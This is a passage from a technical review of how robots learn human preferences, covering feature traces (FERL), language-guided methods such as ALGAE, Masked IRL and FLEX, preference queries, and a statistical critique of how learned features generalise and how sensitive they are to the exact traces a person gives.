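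The setup made the task easier in two ways. First, the algorithm decided when to stop by comparing paths using the true features, which a real robot wouldn't know. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make this judgement instead. Second, the description of the arm's surroundings named only a person, a laptop and a tabletop, and mentioned that the cup was fragile and might slip. Choosing the relevant object from such a short list is easier than finding it in a cluttered kitchen. However, ALGAE's lead over the language model alone increased on a real Spot robot in more cluttered scenes, which included a plant pot, an apple, a towel and a textbook.

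ALGAE needs few demonstrations (three per task on the Spot robot), but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it is effective only when the language model's assumptions match the person's wishes. If someone wants the arm to avoid an old notebook because it was a gift, nothing in a list of objects and positions would suggest that feature.

### Using language to say what to ignore

Masked IRL, from Hwang and colleagues, trains a reward network on raw states instead of producing separate features, and uses language to limit which inputs the reward can depend on. Given an instruction $\ell$, a language model gives each of the 19 inputs a mark $m_j$, which is 1 if relevant and 0 if not. For "Stay away from the laptop", the relevant inputs are the positions of the hand and the laptop, six numbers in all. The other 13 cover the orientation of the hand, the position of the person and the height of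 the table.

During training, the algorithm changes one irrelevant input at a time and penalises any effect on the reward:

$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \text{average over demonstrations of } \sum_{s \in \tau}\ \sum_{j\,:\,m_j = 0} \big| r_\theta(s + \varepsilon e_j,\ \ell) - r_\theta(s,\ \ell) \big|.$$

Here $s + \varepsilon e_j$ is the state $s$ with a random number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 added only to input $j$. If shifting the person's position changes the reward from 2.0 to 1.7, the loss goes up by 0.3. Shifting the laptop adds nothing, because the inner sum covers only the inputs marked 0. The full objective is $L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda L_{\text{mask}}$, where $L_{\text{IRL}}$ is the usual maximum-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ovinnikov and colleagues also penalise dependence on irrelevant properties, but they need several demonstrators to identify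 them, while Masked IRL needs an instruction.

Setting the irrelevant inputs to zero is simpler than using a penalty. It worked with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Demonstrations cannot restore an input that a mistaken mask has deleted, but if the mask only adds a penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh it.

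The baseline was LC-RL, an earlier method whose reward network also receives the instruction but has no mask. Masked IRL was up to 15% better at predicting which of two trajectories a simulated person would prefer, and it used up to 4.7 times less data. On a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The gap between the robot's chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than LC-RL's with masks from the language model and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks, so mistakes in the masks still made the robot's choices worse.

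These mistakes depend on wording. Hwang and colleagues tested vague instructions that left out the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5 tried to clarify each one by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. In the table, precision is the share of inputs marked as relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that the model marked as relevant.

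| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the inputs the model marked as relevant were irrelevant. With vague instructions, nearly half were irrelevant, and the model also failed to mark some relevant inputs. Clarifying the instructions recovered much of the lost precision, and the suggested instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. But each test involved a single feature. When a path avoids several objects at once, the demonstration is less helpful for working out what "Stay away" refers to.

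With a perfect mask, the network would still have to learn a lot from the demonstrations. The mask specifies that the laptop's position matters, but not whether the reward should drop within 30 centimetres of the laptop or within a metre. The end of a feature trace shows this distance directly.

### Editing features with spoken-style corrections

FERL and ALGAE can only add features, while FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026), can also broaden or remove them. The person watches the robot and types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o checks whether the existing features cover the correction and, if they don't, writes code for a new one. It then looks for the intention behind the correction and may broaden the laptop feature to cover all electronics. Finally, it removes features that no longer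 seem relevant. Demonstrations then set the feature weights.

The researchers tested FLEX on a simulated grid in seven scenarios that required different combinations of edits. In one setting, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the robot's initial features determined what needed fixing. For instance, a robot that tracked only its goal and the fridge had to add the stove, broaden that feature to cover all heat sources and drop the fridge. The comparison included ALGAE, a method that starts with a long list of features and only removes them, and a single prompt that asks for a complete new list. The scores use the same 0-to-1 scale as ALGAE's.

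| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Removal only | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Generalise and remove | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

FLEX had the best or joint-best score in every scenario. The researchers built the scenarios around its three operations, so the table shows that the operations work but not how often real users would need each one. In 105 separate trials, the operations had error rates of 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for removing. If these errors are independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one error. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

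A longer test on a simulated arm shows why generalising matters. A phone lies next to a laptop, and the robot avoids both, although it has a feature only for the laptop. The person sees nothing wrong. When someone takes the laptop away, the robot no longer avoids the phone, and the person has to correct it again. A FERL robot with a laptop feature would have the same problem and need new traces for the phone. FLEX instead widened its feature to cover electronics. Its scores stayed high over sequences of five such corrections, while those of the other language-based methods fell.

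Twelve participants also typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes, but the differences in ease of use were not significant. The researchers had assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and a language model could easily predict most of them. The paper acknowledges that FLEX fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, someone who wants coffee kept away from the laptop but not from an old phone might find the broader feature a nuisance.

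When features are written as code, the language model also sets details that a trace would take from the person. The prompt for the arm includes an example feature that is zero beyond 40 centimetres from an object, and the model may well copy that distance. A user who wants more room could type "Stay even further away from the laptop", but FLEX uses corrections only to choose features, not to infer their weights.

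### Asking about what the person neglected

To deal with inattention, Merker and colleagues proposed detecting which features a person neglected in their demonstrations and asking the person to demonstrate again. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu note that this puts the work back on someone who has already struggled with those features. Their robot instead asks the person to choose between two trajectories.

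Suppose that someone watches the laptop so closely that their demonstrations keep passing near their own body. The robot may conclude with some confidence that they like it there, and an ordinary query method would spend its early questions undoing that belief. The new method first divides the features into three groups and edits the robot's beliefs about their weights:

- For features that the person taught well, it keeps the estimates from the demonstrations.
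- For neglected features, it discards the estimates and treats every weight as equally plausible.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, it pulls the weights towards zero.

The robot then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, so the pairs tend to differ in those. The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it.

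In simulations with four relevant and four irrelevant features, the edited beliefs improved the robot's choice of trajectories by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard query method. The largest gain was 30.8%. Adding explanations helped early on, but the results later declined when one feature was neglected. A simulated person who focuses only on the distance from their body gives no information about how to balance it against the laptop, and neither do feature traces.

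In a study with 12 participants, the edited beliefs and the explanations each led to better rewards, and the combination worked best. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer, although one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The demonstrations came from a simulated person. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether it could identify them itself. Merker and colleagues warn that errors in identifying these features carry over into the robot's beliefs. In simulation, the robot sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one and discarded a good estimate.

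They also compared workload ratings with those of 12 people in their previous study, who had guided a robot arm by hand to give new demonstrations. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the queries and 24.2 for the demonstrations, but this difference was not statistically significant. Guiding an arm through feature traces is probably about as physically demanding as giving demonstrations, though dragging a simulated arm would avoid most of the effort. The queries can't replace traces, because they require the robot to already have a set of candidate features, which could come from an engineer, a language model or FERL.

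## How well learned features predict unseen states

Ten feature traces of average length cover about 310 states. The robot then uses the learned feature in every state it can reach, so the feature has to be roughly right in states the traces did not visit. Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real seven-joint JACO arm, with traces from an expert, someone who knew how the algorithm works. The results date from 2021 and also appear in a longer 2022 paper.

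### Six features on a tabletop

The experiment included six features that might matter to someone sharing a table with a robot. For each feature, the expert chose where traces should start so that they would cover enough of the space.

| Feature | Where the value is high | How the traces ran | Traces collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Hand far above the table | From a height down to the surface | 20 |
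| Coffee | Cup tipped or upside down | From upside down to upright, from a few starting poses | 20 |
| Laptop | Hand over the laptop | Outwards in several directions and at several heights | 20 |
| Test laptop location | The same, with the laptop in a new place for the test | The same, with the laptop in various places | 40 |
| Proxemics | Hand close to a person, especially in front | Outwards, going further in front than to the side | 20 |
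| Between objects | Hand over either of two objects or, less so, between them | Outwards from the objects and from the gap | 40 |

Proxemics, a term for the study of personal space, has the formula

$$\phi_{\text{prox}}(s) = \max\left\{0.3 - \sqrt{(x - x_H)^2 + \left(\tfrac{y - y_H}{3}\right)^2},\ 0\right\}.$$

Here $(x, y)$ is the position of the hand seen from above, $(x_H, y_H)$ is the position of the person, and $y$ runs in the direction the person faces. Dividing by 3 stretches the zone forwards. A hand 60 centimetres in front of the person has a value of $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$, the same as a hand 20 centimetres to the side.

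The formula for "between objects" is more of a puzzle. Bobu and colleagues print it as

$$\max\{0.2 - \min\{0.8\,d_{12},\, d_1,\, d_2\},\ 0\},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the horizontal distances from the hand to the two objects and $d_{12}$ is its distance to the line joining them. They describe the feature as lower in the gap than over the objects, but this formula doesn't have that property. The line passes through both objects, so $d_{12}$ is never larger than $d_1$ or $d_2$, and the minimum is always $0.8\,d_{12}$. Every point on the line, including the gap, then gets the maximum value of 0.2. A version that fits the description is

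$$\max\{0.2 - d_1,\ 0.2 - d_2,\ 0.8\,(0.2 - d_{12}),\ 0\},$$

which gives 0.2 over the objects and 0.16 in the gap. It also fits the traces, since the expert had to label the start of any trace that began in the gap. The experiment probably used something like this.

### Ten thousand test states

For each number of traces, Bobu and colleagues trained ten new networks, each on a different random draw of that many traces from the feature's pool. They used up to 10 traces for four of the features and up to 20 or 30 for the two hardest, "test laptop location" and "between objects".

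They then sampled 10,000 states uniformly from everything the arm could reach. Many of these were far from any trace. In each state they compared the learned value with the true one, and they divided the mean squared error by that of untrained networks:

$$E = \frac{\text{mean of } \big(\phi_\psi(s) - \phi_{\text{true}}(s)\big)^2 \text{ for the learned feature}}{\text{the same mean for untrained networks}}.$$

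A perfect feature has a normalised error of 0, and an untrained one has 1 on average. Because the errors are squared, a score of 0.25 means the typical error is half that of an untrained network.

The experimenters made the learning problem easier by giving each network either the 27 positions or the hand's orientation, depending on the feature, because training on both together worked less well.

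### What the networks learned

With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones on coloured maps of the test states. The table feature was highest where the hand was furthest up, and the laptop feature peaked over the laptop. The exception was "between objects", for which the network learned roughly where the objects were but missed the finer structure around them.

The errors followed the same pattern, with table and laptop doing well after only four traces and the more complex features needing more. Bobu and colleagues tested the overall result with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the scatter inside them. Features trained on the largest number of traces had much lower errors than untrained ones ($F(1, 113) = 372.01$, $p < .0001$). The 113 residual degrees of freedom correspond to 120 networks, ten trained and ten untrained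 for each of the six features. By the usual conversion from $F$, training accounts for about 77% of the variation in error that remains after allowing for differences between features.

This is a weak test, since an untrained network contains no information about laptops or tables. The effect of adding traces is more informative. Error fell as the number of traces grew ($F(8, 526) = 21.14$, $p < .0001$), and by the same conversion, the number of traces accounts for about 24% of the remaining variation. The rest comes from other sources, such as which traces each run used.

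The second test pools all six features, and Bobu and colleagues report falling error for "most" of them, so it doesn't establish that each one improved. The 8 and the 526 correspond to nine trace counts per feature, but the two hardest features used larger counts than the others, so the nine levels are presumably steps along each feature's own scale. The test therefore supports the claim that more traces help, but it can't show how much a fifth trace helps after the first four.

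### How low is a low error?

Poor predictions can have a low normalised error when the true feature is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the arm can reach 90 centimetres in every direction, the test states are spread evenly over this circle when seen from above, and the laptop's 30-centimetre zone lies entirely inside it. The zone then covers one ninth of the circle, and the true feature is zero in the rest. Suppose also that the true feature runs from 0 to 1, as the learned one does, and that an untrained network returns about 0.5 everywhere. The table compares some simple guesses.

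| Guess at the laptop feature | Mean squared error | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere (the untrained network) | 0.231 | 1.00 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.019 | 0.08 |
| Correct, except for a missing quarter of the zone | 0.005 | 0.02 |

A network that had learned nothing about the laptop except that most of the table is safe would have a normalised error of 8%. The maps rule this out for the actual experiment, because they show the learned feature peaking in the right place. But the maps are averages over a flattened view, and a gap like the one in the last row is more serious than an error of 2% sounds. A robot that plans paths to keep the laptop penalty low would carry the cup straight through the missing quarter.

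Planning generally makes this worse, because a robot looks for states with a low penalty, including those whose penalty is low only by mistake, while the test gives every reachable state the same weight. A uniform sample is still a sensible way to test a feature before anyone knows which tasks it will serve, but it doesn't measure how often the robot will go wrong.

The scores are also hard to compare between features. If the height of the hand is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an untrained network that always returns 0.5 has a mean squared error of only 0.083. A squared error of 0.01 would then be 12% of the untrained network's error for the table feature, but 4% for the laptop feature.

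### Which states were new

For the laptop feature, the traces stop at the edge of the zone, so most test states lie beyond where the person gave any information. The test mainly measures whether the learned value stays low there. The network's output can't go below zero, so a value that keeps falling past the end of a trace levels off, which may help keep it low.

The table feature is easier to extend to unseen states because it increases linearly with the hand's height. A network that has learned the slope over one part of the table will tend to continue it over the rest.

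All of this concerns new arm positions in a familiar scene. Only "test laptop location" moved an object between training and testing. When the laptop stays put during training, its coordinates are constant inputs. The network can then learn closeness to a fixed spot on the table and ignore the laptop, which is why the learned feature in Lourenço and colleagues' simulation stayed at the old spot when the laptop moved. When the laptop's position varies across traces, the network can fit them all only by comparing the hand's position with the laptop's. It has to learn this comparison from examples, which helps explain why the expert collected twice as many traces.

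A feature written as code has an advantage on unseen states. The language model in Peng and colleagues' ALGAE can write a formula for the distance between two sets of coordinates. If one set is a laptop's position, the formula works wherever the laptop is placed.

The experiment didn't test new kinds of object, and the input format rules out some of them. According to the appendix by Bobu and colleagues, 21 of the 27 input numbers describe the seven joints and the other six describe two objects, which leaves no room for a third. If someone entered a phone's coordinates in place of the laptop's, the feature would treat the phone exactly like a laptop, with the same 30-centimetre zone. The network receives no information about what an object is, so it can't determine whether the zone should apply to a phone.

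A new room would raise similar problems, and the robot would also have to find the objects. Bobu and colleagues assumed the objects' positions were known and suggested that a vision system could supply them. They list using images as input as an unsolved extension, because images are far larger inputs and would need many more traces.

*Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) describes a method that reduces the human input needed. The method first learns a concept such as "near" or "upright" in a simulator, where exact object positions and sizes are available and a small amount of input is enough. The learned concept then automatically labels a large set of simulated sensor readings, and a second network trains on those labels. That network can use real point clouds (sets of 3D points measured by a sensor) without being given the objects' positions. The method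 outperformed its baselines, and the researchers used the concepts to plan movements for a real seven-joint arm. A FERL feature could in principle serve as the automatic labeller, though any gap in the feature would then affect thousands of labels.

### Why the starting points matter

The ordered pairs in a trace constrain the network only along the path of the hand. If a person gives one trace, from above the laptop to the right, closeness to the laptop falls along it, but so does how far left the hand is. A network that learned the latter would predict values that keep rising to the left of the laptop. A second trace to the left rules this out. Both traces still fit a feature that is high along a line running forwards and backwards over the laptop, so the person also needs to move the hand in those directions.

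If all the trace directions fall within one half of a circle, a linear function of position on the table orders every pair correctly. For $N$ straight traces in random directions, the probability that the directions don't all fall within a half circle is $1 - N/2^{N-1}$.

| Traces in random directions | Chance that they surround the laptop |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 81% |
| 10 | 98% |

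The expert chose varied directions, but each run drew traces at random from the pool, so some runs with four traces probably left one side of the laptop uncovered. The feature still did well with four traces. A likely reason is that the tie loss penalises differences in value between trace ends, and on a plain slope, traces in different directions would end at different values.

Coverage matters less for the table feature. Bobu and colleagues advise using a few different starting points, but these don't need to span the whole space. They expect people to choose informative traces easily for distance from an object, but to find it harder for a feature such as slowing down near objects, which requires varying speed as well as position.

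Non-experts seem able to provide enough coverage to teach the simpler features. In the 2022 paper's user study, 12 participants each gave ten traces for table, laptop and proxemics by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. The errors of their features were much closer to those of expert features than to those of untrained networks. One participant was "surprised that with limited coverage it generalized pretty well". The difference between participants and experts was not statistically significant ($p = .096$), but a study of 12 people could easily have missed a real difference. Bobu and colleagues expect non-experts to do somewhat worse than experts.

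A manual showed the participants examples of good and bad traces for teaching the robot, and they practised on a similar feature, closeness to a person. The researchers then showed them a map of what the robot had learned and explained how better traces would have improved the result. Someone who buys a household robot may not get this training.

### Letting the robot choose where to start

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could pick the starting states itself, though they did not test this. It would train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same traces but start with different random parameters. The networks should agree on a state's feature value if the traces determine it, but their predictions will differ if the traces leave it open. The robot would then ask for a trace starting at a state where the predictions differ.

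Suppose the traces so far all run to the right of the laptop, and five networks give these values:

| State | Values from the five networks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Directly over the laptop | 0.97, 1.00, 0.98, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 15 cm to the left | 0.90, 0.20, 0.60, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.26 |

The robot would move its hand to the left of the laptop and ask the person to continue from there. However, FERL by default gives the starts of all traces the same feature value, so it would raise the value 15 centimetres away to match the value directly over the laptop, making the feature worse. The person would have to label the start as, say, 50%, or begin over the laptop and pass through the doubtful state on the way out. The second option seems better because it needs no number.

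*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced the idea of using disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Its algorithm, ReQueST, generates trajectories for a person to label and retrains the models on the answers. It looks for trajectories on which the models disagree, as well as ones with high predicted reward, low predicted reward, or little similarity to those already labelled. Checking states with high predicted reward could be useful for FERL too, because a planner would send the robot into a missing quarter of the laptop zone even if all five networks predicted that it was safe.

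Later methods choose more carefully when to ask for a person's input. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) scores disagreement from 0, when all the models in an ensemble prefer the same one of two trajectory segments, to 1, when they split evenly. It consults the person only if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024), the learner has a fixed budget of demonstrations and decides both when to request one and which state it should start from. The method assumes that the expert can always start exactly there. This is reasonable for traces if the arm can move itself to the starting pose, but less so if the arm would be holding a full cup upside down in that pose.

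Choosing where the hand starts would not fill every gap. To find out whether a laptop feature follows the laptop, the robot needs traces with the laptop in a different place, so it would have to ask the person to move the laptop. This is closer to choosing the environment for a demonstration, as Villin and colleagues do. They prove that the learned reward carries over to unseen environments, except for an error from whatever the chosen environments did not cover. Their results apply to small environments with finitely many states and to rewards that are weighted sums of given features, so they don't extend directly to a network that is still learning the feature "close to the laptop".

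## Whether sensitivity to the exact traces falls as traces are added

A person usually teaches a feature once, with whatever traces they happen to give. If a different ten traces from the same person would have produced a noticeably different laptop feature, the robot's behaviour depends partly on luck. Input sensitivity is how much the learned result changes with a different set of traces of the same size. Bobu and colleagues predicted that it would fall as the number of traces grew, and their conference poster lists this decrease among their findings.

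### The test on 54 standard errors

To measure feature quality, Bobu and colleagues trained ten networks for each number of traces. They used the same networks to measure sensitivity to the exact traces, taking the standard error of the ten normalised errors, which is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$. For example, a standard deviation of 0.10 gives a standard error of about 0.03.

The standard errors fell as the number of traces grew, and an analysis of variance found a significant effect ($F(8, 45) = 3.098$, $p = .0072$). The degrees of freedom imply nine trace counts, which with six features gives 54 standard errors. The test therefore uses only 54 values, although they were computed from 540 networks. Calculated from $F$, the number of traces accounts for about 36% of the variation in the standard errors. Dividing pure noise into nine groups would account for about 15% on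 average, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 24%.

The 45 residual degrees of freedom also imply that the test did not account for differences between features; doing so would have left 40. Some features probably have larger standard errors than others at every trace count, and treating those differences as noise makes an effect of the trace count harder to detect. The test was conservative in this respect, but not in treating the 54 values as independent, because all nine standard errors for a feature come from the same collection of traces.

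The test also doesn't account for the order of the trace counts. It would give the same $F$ if the standard errors rose with more traces instead of falling, so the evidence that they fall comes from the plots. In an early version of the 2021 paper, Bobu and colleagues relied on the plots alone and concluded that with more traces FERL is "insensitive to the exact input received". Their later claim, that it becomes *less* sensitive, is easier to defend.

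### Equal errors can hide different features

The standard error measures how much the networks' errors vary, not how much the learned features vary. Suppose one network misses the left quarter of the laptop zone and another misses the right quarter. In the simplified laptop scene used earlier to interpret normalised error, both have a mean squared error of about 0.005, so the spread between their errors is zero. But the mean squared difference between the two features is about 0.009, and the robot would carry the cup over a different side of the laptop with each network. Comparing the networks' outputs state by state would reveal this difference.

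Errors also tend to bunch together as they shrink, because they can't go below zero. If the errors range from 0.4 to 0.8 with few traces and from 0.1 to 0.2 with many, the standard error falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, but the worst network still has twice the error of the best. The smaller range helps someone using the robot, whatever its cause. But in a case like this, the standard error falls largely because the average error falls. Bobu and colleagues had already tested the average error, so the drop in standard error adds little evidence.

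A small spread can mean that every network is poor. Two straight traces can't surround the laptop, so every run with two leaves one side uncovered. With traces in random directions, the chance of an uncovered side is 50% for four traces and 2% for ten. So runs would differ most in coverage at around four traces, where half of them have a gap, and very little at two or ten. This is a reason to expect sensitivity to fall eventually, but not necessarily with every added trace.

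### Ten draws from one pool

Some of the reported fall in sensitivity comes from how the runs were sampled. Bobu and colleagues drew each run's traces from a shared pool of 20, or 40 for the two hardest features, so runs that use more traces overlap more. With a pool of 20, two runs of two traces each usually share none, while two runs of ten traces each share five on average. If every run used all 20, they would all have the same traces, and the choice of traces could cause no variation however sensitive the method was to it.

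The FERL papers do not address this, but a calculation for simple averages gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose four traces end 20, 20, 30 and 30 centimetres from the laptop, and each run averages two of them. Of the six pairs, one averages 20, four average 25 and one averages 30, for a variance of 8.3. If a run could draw the same trace twice, the variance would be 12.5. Drawing without replacement cuts it by a third, because a run that has drawn a trace ending at 20 centimetres is more likely to draw one ending at 30 next.

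In general, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the values in a pool of $M$ traces. Two draws without replacement have a covariance of $-\sigma^2/(M-1)$. Adding up the variances and covariances for $N$ draws and dividing by $N^2$ gives

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1 - \frac{N-1}{M-1}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{M-N}{M-1}.$$

The factor $\sigma^2/N$ is the variance with independent draws, and the last factor is the reduction due to the limited pool.

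| Traces per run | Pool | Average overlap between two runs | Variance relative to independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 20 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 40 | 25% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 30 | 40 | 75% | 0.26 |

Going from two traces to ten would reduce the standard error of an average to 45% of its original value if the traces were drawn independently. If they are drawn without replacement from a pool of 20, it falls to 33%. The limited pool therefore exaggerates the fall, though most of it would also happen with independent draws. The exaggeration is greatest for the feature that Bobu and colleagues tested with up to 30 of its 40 traces, where any two runs that use 30 traces must share at least 20.

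This is only an analogy, since a neural network doesn't average its traces. A trace that fills a gap on the left of the laptop may change the feature much more than one that repeats a direction already covered. The factors in the table therefore can't be used to correct the published standard errors. Still, overlap between runs makes their training data more alike, whatever the learning method. Sensitivity to the traces probably falls as traces are added, though less steeply than it appears to in the plots.

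### Random starts and longer training

The networks could also differ because training begins with random parameters and visits the pairs in random order, so two networks trained on the same traces may learn somewhat different features. Bobu and colleagues describe the ten runs in one place as using different trace sets and in another as ten random seeds. They do not say whether the networks all started with the same parameters. The README for the published code, *FERL*, gives settings for the number of traces and the size of the network, but no instructions for reproducing the random draws.

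If both the traces and the starting parameters changed, the variance of the error $E$ has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(E) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\text{average error for a trace set}\big)}_{\text{choice of traces}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } \operatorname{Var}\big(E \text{ within a trace set}\big)}_{\text{random training}}.$$

Training several networks on each trace set would separate the effect of the traces from the effect of random training. Suppose two networks trained on set A have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, and two trained on set B have errors of 0.20 and 0.24. The averages are 0.12 and 0.22, so the choice of traces contributes $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the variance and random training contributes $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. The FERL experiments trained one network per set, which gives only the total variance.

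Adding traces also lengthens training. With 100 passes through the data in batches of 32 pairs, two traces of 31 states give 930 ordered pairs and, after copying, 10 ties, or about 2,900 updates. Ten traces give 5,100 pairs and ties, or almost 16,000 updates. With more updates, the finished network may depend less on its random starting point, which would reduce the spread even if the choice of traces mattered as much as before. For a network this small, 2,900 updates may well be enough, but the experiment does not rule out this explanation.

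Bobu and colleagues also chose by hand whether each network received positions or orientations. When the algorithm made this choice, the results varied more between runs because it sometimes picked the wrong inputs. The published fall in sensitivity therefore applies when someone has already chosen the right kind of input for each network.

### The comparison with demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues also predicted that FERL would be less sensitive to its input than ME-IRL, the baseline that learns a neural network reward from demonstrations. They tested this in the online setting, where the robot already knows some features and must learn one more. Each method learned three different rewards ten times, and they measured each result's distance from the true reward. With ten traces for FERL or ten demonstrations for ME-IRL, FERL's standard errors were significantly smaller ($F(1, 4) = 12.10$,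 $p = .0254$).

Three rewards and two methods give only six standard errors, which can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if all three of ME-IRL's values were larger than all three of FERL's, a split that extreme in either direction would occur by chance 10% of the time, so a test based only on ranks could not reach the usual 5% threshold. The reported $p$ value depends on assuming that the standard errors are normally distributed, and three values per method are too few to check this.

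The reported 4 residual degrees of freedom are also puzzling. Bobu and colleagues report that they adjusted for the task, but with six values, a separate adjustment for each of the three tasks would leave 2. Comparing three values with three others, without adjusting for the task, would leave 4.

The shared pools are less of a problem here because ten is half the pool for both methods. Bobu and colleagues had 20 demonstrations for each task and 20 traces for each of the three taught features. But while all the traces for a feature taught the same thing, some demonstrations concerned only the new feature, some only a known one, and some both, so a random ten could contain too few of one kind. Giving every draw the same mix of demonstrations would show how much of ME-IRL's sensitivity came from differences in the mix.

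ME-IRL also has to learn more from its data, since its network must produce a reward from raw positions while FERL learns one feature and its weight. FERL was designed to have this advantage, which makes a large difference in sensitivity plausible. Bobu and colleagues suggest that ME-IRL overfits to its demonstrations, and acknowledge that more demonstrations might solve the problem but would require more work from the person. They did not test sensitivity when FERL had to learn every feature from scratch, where errors in several features could combine.

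### Mistakes that every trace shares

More traces average out random errors, such as stopping too early once and too late the next time, but not a mistake that the person makes every time. Suppose someone wants the arm to stay 30 centimetres from the laptop, but finds the arm awkward to move and usually lets go at about 20, with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. The average stopping distance has a standard deviation of 1.3 centimetres over ten traces and 0.4 over a hundred. The estimate gets more precise, but the zone around the laptop remains about 10 centimetres too small.

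For a learned feature $\hat\phi$ and a true feature $\phi$, the expected squared error at a state splits into these two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\phi(s) - \phi(s))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi(s)] - \phi(s)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat\phi(s)\big)}_{\text{variance}},$$

where the expectation covers all the sets of traces the person might have given. Input sensitivity is about the variance. A habit that affects every set equally changes only the bias.

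The FERL experiments could detect such a habit because the researchers knew the true feature. The habit would have raised the average error even if the standard error stayed small. In a real home, nobody has a formula for the true feature to compare against. If a person taught the laptop feature again with ten new traces and got nearly the same map, they might reasonably conclude that the robot had learned it correctly, even if both sets of traces contained the same mistake. Training an ensemble of networks on the same traces wouldn't help either, because every network could learn the same zone, and that zone could be too small.

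Ten copies of one trace are an extreme case of shared mistakes. As Bobu and colleagues remark, they are no better than a single copy. Each ordered pair appears ten times, which multiplies that part of the loss by ten without changing which network minimises it. Each tie between copies compares a state with itself, so the two values are always equal. In practice, the copies only make training longer.

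Most people's traces fall somewhere between exact copies and independent examples. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two traces by the same person, measured across people, the variance of an average over $N$ traces is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big).$$

Ten traces reduce the variance to 10% if $\rho = 0$, to 55% if $\rho = 0.5$, and not at all if $\rho = 1$. Two independent traces would do about as well as ten with $\rho = 0.5$, and no number of traces with that correlation can bring the variance below half. Traces from other people with different habits would reduce it further, but would also blur a personal feature such as personal space.

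The FERL user study has some data on this, since each of the 12 participants gave their own ten traces per feature. The sets did not overlap, and they differed by habit as well as by accident. But the published comparison can't show whether sensitivity falls as traces are added, because every set had ten traces. The study's expert sets are a poor benchmark for spread. The researchers drew 12 sets of ten from a pool of 20, so the sets overlapped heavily. They describe these as sets that gave errors similar to those on the real arm, and if they selected the sets for that similarity, that would have narrowed the spread further.

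### When the model of the person is wrong

A robot can also infer the wrong reward if it misunderstands how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even a very mild departure from the assumed model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The analysis assumes that the robot observes the person's behaviour perfectly, so unlimited data would not solve the problem.

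One of their examples is discounting. Suppose one path brings the arm close to the laptop straight away, for a laptop total of 2, and another brings it close to a person ten seconds later, for a total of 3. Someone who minds both equally should prefer the first path. But if they discount the future by 10% a second, the later penalty counts as only $3 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 1.05$, so they choose the second. A robot that assumes no discounting would infer that they care at least one and a half times as much about the laptop as about the person. A thousand identical demonstrations would make it more confident in this wrong conclusion, which would hardly vary from one set of demonstrations to the next.

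*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, only classified an inferred reward as equivalent to the true one or not, so it didn't show whether a small mistake in the model might cause only a small error. The 2024 paper measures the error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all behaviour the same way, to 1. Skalse and Abate proved that, for the standard models of choice, even a tiny mistake in the discount rate rules out any guarantee that the error is below 0.5. This is a worst case over all possible rewards, so typical errors may be much smaller.

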